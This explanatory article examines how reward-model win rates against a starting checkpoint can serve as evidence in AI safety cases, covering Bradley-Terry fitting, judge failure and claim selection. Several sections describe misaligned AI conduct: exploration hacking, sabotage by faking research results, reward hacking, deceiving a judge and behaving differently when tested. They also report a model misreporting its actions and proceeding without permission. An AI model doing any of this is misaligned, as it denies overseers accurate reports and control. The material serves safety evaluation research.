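# Reward-model win rates across prompt distributions as evidence in safety cases

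## Reward models, win rates and safety cases

A reward model assigns a numerical score to an answer to a given prompt. Developers fit it to people's choices between answers, so that preferred answers score higher. They mainly use it in training, adjusting a language model until its answers score highly. They can also use it as a judge. To compare the model a training run produced (the trained model) with the saved model the run started from (the starting checkpoint), they give both the same prompts and score the answers with the reward model. The trained model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer scores higher, with ties counting as half.

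Suppose a developer's trained model wins on 800 of 1,000 in-domain prompts, which come from the same population as the training prompts but were not used in training. It also wins on 700 of 1,000 out-of-domain prompts, which come from a different population. There are no ties. The developer wants to cite these win rates, 80% and 70%, in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated context. What claims do these win rates support?

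Reward-model win rates alone show only that one scoring function rated one model's answers above another's more often than not. Any claim about safety needs further premises, mostly about the scoring function and how the developer obtained it.

### Fitting a reward model to pairs of answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the procedure that later work treats as standard. Labellers wrote example answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers to produce the starting checkpoint. Labellers then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 pairs. They trained a reward model on the pairs and used its scores as the reward in a final stage of reinforcement learning.

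The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on training from human feedback, describes the common design, in which a linear layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. Labellers supply choices and no numbers, so the fitting needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores rA and rB,

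P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The formula assumes that each answer has a positive strength, and that the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r) and dividing top and bottom by exp(rA) gives the expression above.

Suppose a user asks how to clean mould off a bathroom wall. Answer A recommends bleach and warns against mixing it with ammonia. Answer B recommends bleach without the warning. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller would choose A about 73 times in 100. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's choice. For this pair, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. If the labeller chose B, the next training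 step narrows or reverses the gap.

Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model fitted to such data also learns from noisy labels, even on familiar prompts.

### Why scores do not compare across prompts

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both scores for the mould question leaves the difference at 1.0, since (rA + 5) − (rB + 5) = rA − rB, so the predicted preference and the loss don't change.

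| Prompt | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | P(A preferred to B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mould, as fitted | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Mould, with 5 added | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Another prompt, as fitted | −3.0 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write it as C(x), where x is the prompt, and note that every choice of C(x) fits the preference data equally well. In the table, the better answer to the other prompt scores −3.0, while the answer that leaves out the ammonia warning scores 1.0. This difference doesn't show which answer is better, because no labeller compared the two.

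A developer's reported average score could fall from 1.4 in-domain to 0.6 out-of-domain without any decline in quality, solely because the constant added to all of a prompt's scores differs between prompts. Win rates avoid this problem because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. However, they count a narrow win as much as a large one.

Some common adjustments to reward-model scores do not make them comparable across prompts. InstructGPT's developers shifted all scores by a single amount so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, which leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of several reward models, and a median of scores with different constants is meaningless. They therefore added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. This allows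 scores from different reward models to be combined, but it does not show whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another.

But this limitation comes from the data, and a developer could collect different data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows comparisons across prompts, and argues that these can improve label quality. Reward models fitted to labels on single answers, such as toxicity ratings, have no free constant either.

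A single Bradley-Terry score is not the probability that an answer is acceptable, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that uses such as safety gating need an extra calibration step. Gaps between scores also call for some caution. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that a choice between two answers shows which one is preferred but not how strongly, so the size of a fitted gap depends on how the reward model generalises from one comparison to the next.

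### From scores to a trained model

In the reinforcement-learning stage the language model answers training prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model used here is the training reward model. If the algorithm pursued its score alone, it would also reinforce whatever the reward model scores too generously. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and maximise the average over training prompts of

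score − β × KL divergence from the starting checkpoint

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from the starting checkpoint's. For each answer, the difference is the natural logarithm of its probability under the trained model minus the natural logarithm of its probability under the starting checkpoint. An answer whose probability has doubled contributes ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The KL divergence is the average of these differences over the trained model's own answers, and it is zero if the two models are identical. With β at 0.1, the doubling lowers the score by 0.069 points.

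The coefficient β has a large effect on the trained model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution, in which the ideal trained model assigns each answer its old probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For the mould question, where the score gap is 1.0, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of 2.7 if β is 1 and about 22,000 if β is 0.1. The per-prompt constant drops out here too, because it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. The constant therefore does no harm in training, which helps explain why developers can leave it unsettled.

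*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the reward model's training data. The second reason matters for any later win rate because a reward model's scores are most reliable near that data. But Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that the preference pairs generally come from a model other than the starting checkpoint, so staying near the checkpoint does not guarantee staying near the pairs. The penalty is also averaged only over training prompts, so it does not directly limit how far the model moves on other kinds of prompts.

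The starting checkpoint is thus both the anchor for the penalty during training and the model against which the trained model is compared afterwards. The judge is chosen separately. If the training reward model is the judge, a high win rate partly reflects successful optimisation and may hide over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. An independent judge is one whose scores were not used in the training run.

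The evaluator used to compute a win rate can be more or less independent of the reward model used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues computed win rates against the starting checkpoint with a larger reward model, but worried that it might share the training reward model's errors because both had learned from the same preference data. So they also used PaLM-2-Large, a general-purpose language model that had not been exposed to that data. They asked it which of two answers was better, eight times in each order, and took the majority verdict. The InstructGPT researchers had people compare the answers instead.

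### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the car and healthcare industries have since adopted them. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also uses the term for AI systems, and ties each argument for safety to one setting in which developers train or deploy the system. A safety case for a summarisation tool inside one company therefore does not cover a public chatbot that uses the same model.

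A common way to lay out the structure is the claims-arguments-evidence notation. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is data, a proof or some other information in its support, and an argument explains why the evidence suffices. With the illustrative figures, a fragment might read:

- Claim: on prompts unlike those in training, the trained model gives less harmful answers than the starting checkpoint.
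- Argument: the judge scores the less harmful of two answers higher, so the model that wins most comparisons is the less harmful one.
- Evidence: the trained model won on 700 of 1,000 out-of-domain prompts.

The argument depends nearly entirely on its middle line. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call this kind of step a substitution. It replaces a claim that is hard to support (less harmful) with one that is easier to support (scored higher), and the writer must add a further claim that the easier one captures what mattered in the original. For some reward models that further claim would be false. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A reward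 model fitted to those training labels could well have scored the compliant answer higher when the request itself was harmful.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt that a piece of evidence supports its claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes undermining from undercutting defeaters. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence itself, as when a reviewer finds that 150 of the "out-of-domain" prompts were in the training set. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the 700 wins were counted correctly, for instance by showing that the judge rewards length. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports some evidence of this bias. When labellers improved summaries by shortening them, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators chose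 it 76.4% of the time.

### Failure of the model and failure of the judge

A win rate depends on both the trained model's behaviour and the judge's assessment of it, and either can fail on new prompts. The drop from 80% to 70% may therefore mean that training helped less on unfamiliar prompts, but it could also come from errors by the judge. Each row below gives 700 wins on 1,000 out-of-domain prompts, and all the numbers are again illustrative.

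| What happened out-of-domain | Prompts where the trained model's answer is truly better | Of those, scored as wins | Wins scored in error | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The improvement shrank and the judge stayed accurate | 700 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| The improvement held at 800 and the judge became unreliable | 800 | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| The improvement vanished and the judge leaned towards the trained model | 500 | 500 | 200 | 700 |

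Judge accuracy is the share of answer pairs on which the judge agrees with a trusted label. In this example, the unreliable judge and the leaning judge each make 200 mistakes, so both have an accuracy of 80%. But the trained model is actually better on four in five prompts in the unreliable judge's case, and on only half in the leaning judge's case. Since the win rate and judge accuracy are the same in both cases, a reviewer also needs to know in which direction the judge errs.

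In alignment research, Buhl and colleagues similarly separate reward misspecification, where the reward does not match the developer's intentions, from goal misgeneralisation, where a system departs from the intended objective in new environments. Both terms describe what can go wrong in training, but a judge can fail during measurement even if training went well.

A safety case that describes prompts as "out-of-domain" should therefore specify whether they are new to the trained model, the reward model, or both. The two models' training prompts can differ even within a single project. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on prompts from both customers and labellers, while the reinforcement-learning stage used only customers' prompts. A new labeller-written prompt would therefore have been out-of-domain for the reinforcement-learning stage but in-domain for the reward model. If the win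 rate fell on such prompts, that would suggest a problem with the trained model rather than the reward model. If it fell on prompts unfamiliar to both, either model could be the cause.

A judge can also fail on familiar prompts because training changes the answers it scores, a problem called response shift. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds, and found that their accuracies on held-out preference pairs were nearly the same. For summaries of Reddit posts, the smallest models averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. After reinforcement learning, the reward models agreed less in their rankings of the resulting answers to validation prompts, especially where the KL penalty was weak. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmark accuracy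 can mislead if the benchmark's prompts or answers differ from those the reward model meets in use.

Researchers can measure the two kinds of failure separately, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* did early on. Its models learned to summarise Reddit posts and then summarised news articles without further training. In human ratings, the larger language model did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries. The reward models' scores matched labellers' choices between news summaries 62.4% of the time for the smaller model and 66.5% for the larger, while labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. Both the language model and the reward models transferred well, though the change was small, from one kind of English summary to another.

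## Deciding which safety claim the win rate is meant to support

A developer could use 700 wins on 1,000 out-of-domain prompts to support a modest claim or an ambitious one. The choice determines how much other evidence the safety case needs. The developer should choose the claim before computing the win rate, so that the result can't influence the wording. The claims below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

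| Claim | What the developer must add to the win rate |
|---|---|
| Training raised the reward | The size of the wins and losses, and the same test conditions for both models |
| People would prefer the new answers on these prompts | Evidence that the judge agrees with people about these two models' answers |
| The preference extends to other prompts | A sample from a named population of other prompts, and evidence that the judge stays accurate there |
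| Harmful answers became rarer | Labels for harm on both models' answers, on prompts that can draw harmful answers |
| Harmful answers in deployment stay below a stated rate | A count of the trained model's harmful answers, prompts that represent deployment, and a reason to expect the rate to last |

The claims about harm need different evidence from the claims about preference. A developer could support the claims about harm without any win rate.

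### Higher scores and human preferences

If the judge is the reward model used in training, the 800 in-domain wins come close to showing that training raised the reward. Both models answered the same prompts, so if they also had the same instructions and sampling settings, the training run is the only difference between them.

Training optimizes the average score, while a win rate records only which answer scored higher. If the trained model wins on 800 prompts by 0.5 points each and loses on 200 by 3 points each, its win rate is 80%, but its average score has fallen by 0.2 points (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2). The developer should therefore also report the average score gap between the two models' answers. Any constant that the reward model adds to all answers to the same prompt cancels within each gap, so the gaps can be averaged across prompts.

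To claim that people would prefer the new answers, the developer also needs to know how often the judge disagrees with people. If it disagrees with them on 20% of the in-domain pairs, then with 800 wins, people could prefer the new answer on anywhere from 600 to all 1,000 prompts. People should label pairs of these two models' answers for this check, because a judge that was accurate on older answers may be less accurate under response shift.

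The developer must also say whose judgement the claim refers to. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in human judgement to average out during training, but worry about systematic ones, such as a weakness for emotional appeals. They suggest comparing human judgements with the correct answers in fields such as mathematics, but warn that the results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. For those questions, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones.

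### Extending the claim to other prompts

"Other prompts" is too vague a population to sample from. Suppose the 1,000 out-of-domain prompts are half legal questions and half medical ones, and the trained model wins on 450 of the legal questions and 250 of the medical ones. Its overall win rate is 70%, but it is only level with the starting checkpoint on medicine. A claim about "unfamiliar prompts" would therefore be misleading, while the 90% win rate on legal questions would support a stronger claim about them than the average suggests.

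The developer should name the population in the claim and measure judge accuracy within it. To extend the claim to a population that nobody sampled, the developer must also explain why the models and the judge should behave similarly there.

### Why a comparison gives no level of safety

Suppose the developer has an ideal judge for comparing safety, which always prefers a harmless answer to a harmful one and decides by style only when both answers are harmless or both harmful. Even with this judge, 700 wins on 1,000 prompts are compatible with very different amounts of harm, as these invented cases show.

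| Case | Starting checkpoint's harmful answers | Trained model's harmful answers | How the trained model wins on 700 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training removed harm | 700 | 0 | Its harmless answers beat harmful ones |
| Both models are unsafe | 900, on the same prompts | 900, on the same prompts | Better style |
| Both models are safe | 0 | 0 | Better style |
| Training added harm | 0 | 300 | Better style on the prompts where both are harmless |

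Where training added harm, the trained model gives harmful answers to 300 prompts that the checkpoint handled safely. With a judge that makes no mistakes, it loses on all 300 and wins on the rest. A real reward model may put helpfulness or style ahead of harmlessness, which allows an even wider range of outcomes.

To show that harmful answers became rarer, the developer needs to find the prompts on which only one of the models gave a harmful answer. If only the checkpoint did so on 60 prompts and only the trained model did on 20, harmful answers fell by 40. Prompts on which both models or neither gave a harmful answer don't affect that difference. These two cases also look identical in a comparison, so the win rate can't show how many harmful answers remain. If the quality of every answer from both models dropped by the same amount, a 70% win rate would stay at 70%.

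### Claiming a rate in deployment

Safety cases usually aim at a conclusion about absolute risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk. In its sketches of safety arguments, Anthropic describes the ideal conclusion as a bound on the probability that training or deploying a system causes a catastrophe.

Suppose a developer claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers will be harmful. A thousand test prompts are too few to establish a rate that low, even if every answer is harmless. If the system gives a million answers a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 100 harmful answers a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what harm those answers can do, so the developer must defend the threshold as well as the measurement.

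The test prompts must also resemble what the system will encounter in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff observed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. A win rate on single answers would be even less likely to reveal failures that emerge over a long series of actions.

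Relative evidence is more useful when the older model has a long record of acceptable behaviour in real use. A developer could then use paired labels for harm to argue that the new model is no worse. But if the older model is a checkpoint from partway through development, it may have no such record.

A comparison can also be enough to stop a release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had performed worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was less honest with users about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead without asking permission, according to the interview, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI cancelled the release. An improvement on the same tests would not, by itself, have shown that the newer model was safe.

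### When "better" means more helpful

A judge that reads only the final answer could easily rate a false report of finished work above an honest report of unfinished work, because the false report looks more helpful. More generally, a reward model fitted to overall preferences combines several qualities in one number, and the developer may not know how much each contributes.

Suppose a reward model has in effect learned to score an answer as its helpfulness minus w times its harmfulness. A user asks how to read a partner's private messages. Working instructions have helpfulness 3 and harmfulness 1, while a refusal that suggests talking to the partner has helpfulness 0.5 and harmfulness 0. The instructions score higher whenever w is below 2.5.

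On ordinary prompts, where neither answer is harmful, the win rate is the same whatever w is, so these prompts can't show how the reward model trades helpfulness against safety. If only 20 of the 1,000 out-of-domain prompts invite a harmful answer, the trained model could answer all 20 harmfully and still win on 700. Conversely, a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests may lose comparisons as it becomes safer.

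The developer could have a separate judge assess harm alone, using written criteria, and report that result beside the preference win rate. This assessment is still needed when training includes safety data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, considers it an open question whether methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback can reliably deal with the design of the training signal.

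### An absolute argument built on training

Buhl and colleagues show how evidence about training could fit into an argument for an absolute claim. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper, after which developers reset the datacentre.

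The developers train the agent through debate. One copy, the prover, answers a question and breaks its case into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, assigns probabilities to those claims. A model that simulates human judges decides the outcome, which determines the reward. The safety argument then rests on four key claims:

- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much from any change of policy.
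- In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate stays below a limit, ε, during deployment, because training continues.
- An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

A win rate is mainly evidence about whether training worked. The researchers accept diminishing returns from further training as evidence that training has converged, together with a check that the outputs look roughly reasonable. Beating the starting checkpoint is weaker evidence of convergence, because a model can be far ahead of its starting point and still be improving quickly. Comparing successive checkpoints would test for diminishing returns more directly. If each new checkpoint at first won 65% of comparisons with the one before, and later won only 51%, returns would be diminishing.

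The claim that the reward tracks honesty needs separate support. The researchers would support it with a proof that their form of debate approximates an exhaustive one, in which judges examine every possible line of argument. They would also want evidence that such a debate reaches true conclusions and that the judges have no large systematic bias. A higher win rate under the training reward cannot replace that proof or evidence, because if the judge accepts confident falsehoods, a model can win more often by becoming more confidently wrong. An independent judge with access to correct answers would provide some evidence about honesty, but only for questions with known answers.

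During deployment, the agent's answers and actions continue to go through debate, and developers regularly retrain it on the results. This limits the damage from unfamiliar inputs if the stakes are low. If one decision can lose at most ρ and developers retrain after every k decisions, the loss before the next correction is at most ρk. For example, if ρ is £100 and k is 1,000, the loss is at most £100,000. A developer who releases a model with fixed parameters cannot rely on this argument. Their safety case would have to depend more on evidence from out-of-domain prompts, and 700 wins on one set of those prompts would be a poor substitute for continued correction.

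The final claim requires a calculation about the setting. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run, 1 in 1,000 actions is bad, and successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions. A run would then contain 2 bad actions on average, far too few for sabotage. But 25 runs would contain 50 on average, so the argument depends on preventing runs from coordinating. Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors could be as damaging as possible, because nobody can yet tell where the reward signal fails. A win rate doesn't provide the error rate, the number of actions or the number of bad actions that sabotage requires.

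### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids some high-reward strategies so that training does not reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

A model that avoids a higher-reward strategy during training can produce the same evidence as one that was trained successfully. Suppose the average reward levels off at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model may have found the best available strategy, or it may be avoiding one that would earn 0.9. The reward curve is flat in both cases, and the win rate against the starting checkpoint could be identical.

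Buhl and colleagues therefore call for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model is not giving up substantial reward. Nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees, but they suggest some ideas. One is to keep the prover fixed and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that the prover had not been giving up substantial reward. Another is to have a trusted model produce many answers and use the best one to estimate what more exploration could achieve.

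A developer could adapt this second idea by comparing the trained model's single answer with the best of, say, 16 answers from the starting checkpoint. If the trained model usually lost, the checkpoint could produce higher-scoring answers that training had not taught the model to give reliably. Exploration hacking would be only one possible explanation, since the KL penalty also limits how much the model changes, and the judge may overrate the answer it scores highest. The developer would also have to trust the checkpoint not to hold back in the same way.

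An exploration guarantee does little for safety if the reward is wrong because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, more exploration of a bad reward function does not necessarily lead to better outcomes. If a reward model overrates long answers, training with thorough exploration will produce longer answers. The researchers do not think their sketch is a strong argument with current techniques, but they suggest that several independent arguments, each with flaws, might combine into a decent safety case. A win rate could be one piece of evidence in such a case.

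### What developers ask of safety cases for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* asks developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training and fine-tuning, and to deploy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models that reach its Critical capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to deploy them. Anthropic's 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, called for an "affirmative case" that identified the risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced those risks to acceptable levels.

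OpenAI's requirements became more specific after July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, saying it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). On 28 September it published guidelines for such evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

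The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. According to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. A developer who followed them in full would therefore still need a separate argument to support a claim about harmful answers in deployment.

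A win rate would fit most naturally under the measurement of alignment, which in thezvi's outline includes offline evaluations and worst-case stress tests. Several of the outline's other requirements would affect how much a reviewer could trust the win rate. Developers should review training datasets and adjust graders to penalise reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in unintended ways. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks progress. If the trained model recognises the test prompts and behaves differently on them, 700 wins may not carry over to real use.

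The choice of judge also matters. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that developers should be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, including data generation and grading. If such a model graded answers for the reward model's training data, the reward model might have learned its errors, and the developer would need to reconsider any win rate that relied on that reward model. The report also describes reviews by several senior managers, each of whom can veto a run. Those in charge of the run remain accountable for the safety case.

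thezvi calls the full guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases and require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies heavily on security and sandboxing, which restricts what a model can access, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. In late November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A preference win rate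 does not measure whether they can.

OpenAI has also arranged for outside assessors to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. Its evidence will include training data, checkpoints and records of training interventions. A win rate under the training reward model shows how well the trained model learned to earn the reward, whereas Apollo will assess which behavior earned it. If some of the reward came from deceiving the judge, a rise in the win rate from 70% to 80% could mean that the model had become better at deception.

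## Computing the win rate against the starting checkpoint

To compute the win rate, the developer collects answers from both models under the same conditions and has the judge score them:

1. Fix the starting checkpoint, the system prompt, the sampling temperature and the maximum answer length.
2. Draw an answer from each model to every prompt.
3. Score each answer with the reward model.
4. For each prompt, record 1 if the trained model's answer scores higher, 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0 if it scores lower.
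5. Average these results over the prompts.

Both models need the same generation settings. If the starting checkpoint had a shorter length limit, the judge might score its answers lower for stopping mid-sentence, and the trained model's win rate would rise for a reason unrelated to training.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also counts ties as half a win, so any model's expected win rate against itself is 50%. The developer can therefore check the procedure by drawing two sets of answers from the checkpoint and treating one set as the trained model's. On 1,000 independent prompts, the win rate should fall between about 47% and 53% in 95 of 100 attempts. A result of 58% would suggest a fault, such as mismatched system prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar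 null test.

The developer should also state the rule for ties, because conventions differ. Some judges compare two answers directly, and their verdict can depend on which answer comes first. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) runs each comparison in both orders and discards pairs with inconsistent verdicts. With 600 wins, 200 losses and 200 inconsistent pairs, discarding the inconsistent pairs gives a win rate of 75%, while counting them as ties, worth half a win each, gives 70%.

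The temperature controls how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because this also changes the behaviour under study. The developer should use the temperature planned for deployment.

Drawing more answers is a better way to reduce noise. Four answers from each model allow 16 comparisons per prompt, which the developer can average into one result. But extra answers don't replace extra prompts. In one of Miller's examples, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Four answers per question then halve the variance, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

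### Hard and soft win rates

The procedure above gives the hard win rate, which does not depend on the size of each win. The soft win rate replaces each 1, 0.5 or 0 with the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller would prefer the trained model's answer. This probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the trained model's score minus the checkpoint's.

The invented cases below all have 800 wins and 200 losses.

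| Case | Gap on each win | Gap on each loss | Hard win rate | Soft win rate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow wins, heavy losses | 0.5 | −3 | 80% | 50.7% | −0.2 |
| The same scores, doubled | 1 | −6 | 80% | 58.5% | −0.4 |
| Equal margins | 1 | −1 | 80% | 63.9% | 0.6 |
| Heavy wins, narrow losses | 3 | −0.5 | 80% | 83.8% | 2.3 |

Doubling the scores changes the soft win rate without changing which answer wins. The soft win rate therefore predicts people's choices only if the scores are on the right scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models on labels that always favoured the better answer, however small the difference. This left the predicted probabilities miscalibrated, so they rescaled the scores using separate labels that recorded probabilities.

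With a well-calibrated judge, the soft win rate keeps information that the hard one discards. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that ranking models by a language model judge's continuous preferences was more accurate than rounding those preferences to wins, losses and ties. A developer should report both win rates, because a hard win rate far above the soft one shows that many of the wins were narrow.

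### Why average reward is a poor substitute

Reward scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. This constant cancels in the average gap between the two models' scores, but not in either model's own average reward, so a model's average reward can't be compared across prompt sets. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores on HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated answers, but for almost none of the variation in the human ratings.

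Differences in raw scores between prompts can still be meaningful. In the older HelpSteer data, human ratings varied between prompts, and all six reward models got worse at picking the best 30% of answers from the whole collection when each score was reduced by the average score of other answers to the same prompt. But an average reward doesn't show how much of it reflects quality.

The average gap can also mislead, because a few extreme scores can dominate it. A single gap of 200 points among 1,000 prompts adds 0.2 to the average but counts as only one win.

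### The case for win rates

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only measure of a model that follows from preference data alone. They ask any measure to satisfy two conditions:

- Preference consistency: if there is one prompt and each model always gives the same answer to it, the measure must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer.
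- Prevalence consistency: prompts and answers must count in proportion to how often they occur. If a model gives a bad answer one time in ten, that answer should have a tenth of the weight.

They prove that a measure satisfies both conditions only if it has the form

average of h(P(trained model's answer preferred to checkpoint's answer))

where the average runs over prompts and both models' answers, and h is any strictly increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate.

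Two other common measures are ranking accuracy and average reward. A model's accuracy at ranking a fixed set of answers violates prevalence consistency, because the model may rarely write those answers itself. Average reward has the required form, with h as the log-odds and a constant added, if the Bradley-Terry formula holds, but people's preferences may not follow that formula. The ordinary win rate does not depend on the formula, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also points out.

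The proof assumes that pairwise preferences are the only evidence, so it gives no reason to ignore harm labels, which add information that preferences may lack. It also takes the prompts, the opponent and the judge as given, so a win rate can meet both conditions and still measure the wrong thing. Finally, the proof doesn't specify h. Different choices of h can favour different models unless the Bradley-Terry formula holds, in which case one model maximises the win rate for every choice of h.

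The theorem applies to the hard win rate only when it measures how often the reward model scores one answer above another. As a measure of people's preferences, the hard win rate violates preference consistency because it counts an answer that 51% of people prefer the same as one that 99% prefer. The soft win rate avoids this problem if its probabilities are accurate.

Zhang and Ranganath also trained small language models to win more often, using several versions of the training objective. The same judge model labelled the preference data and computed the final win rates. The trained models won between 34% and 70% of comparisons against their starting models, so some runs made the model worse by the judge's standard. How well a run minimised its training loss predicted its win rate better than the choice of objective did. The 80% in-domain win rate is therefore some evidence that optimisation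 worked, since training doesn't guarantee even 50%.

### Choosing the checkpoint

Developers sometimes report results against models other than the starting checkpoint, which changes what the win rate measures.

| Opponent | What the comparison measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | All training after pretraining | The win rate may be close to 100%, which hides differences between good models |
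| Instruction-tuned checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began | The reinforcement-learning run | The checkpoint may itself be unsafe |
| Previous release | The effect of replacing the model people now use | It mixes this run with every other change since that release |

The choice of opponent can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, using each in turn as the common opponent for ranking the others. With the main judge, the ranking's correlation with human rankings was 0.32 when the opponent was o3, the strongest model, and between 0.38 and 0.58 with each of the others. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't help rank the other models. A very weak opponent causes the same problem when it loses to every other model on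 a prompt.

For ranking many models, the researchers recommend comparing each one with an opponent of middling ability. If there is a natural baseline, they recommend using it instead and drawing no conclusions about pairs of models that don't include it. For a claim about a training run, the natural baseline is the starting checkpoint.

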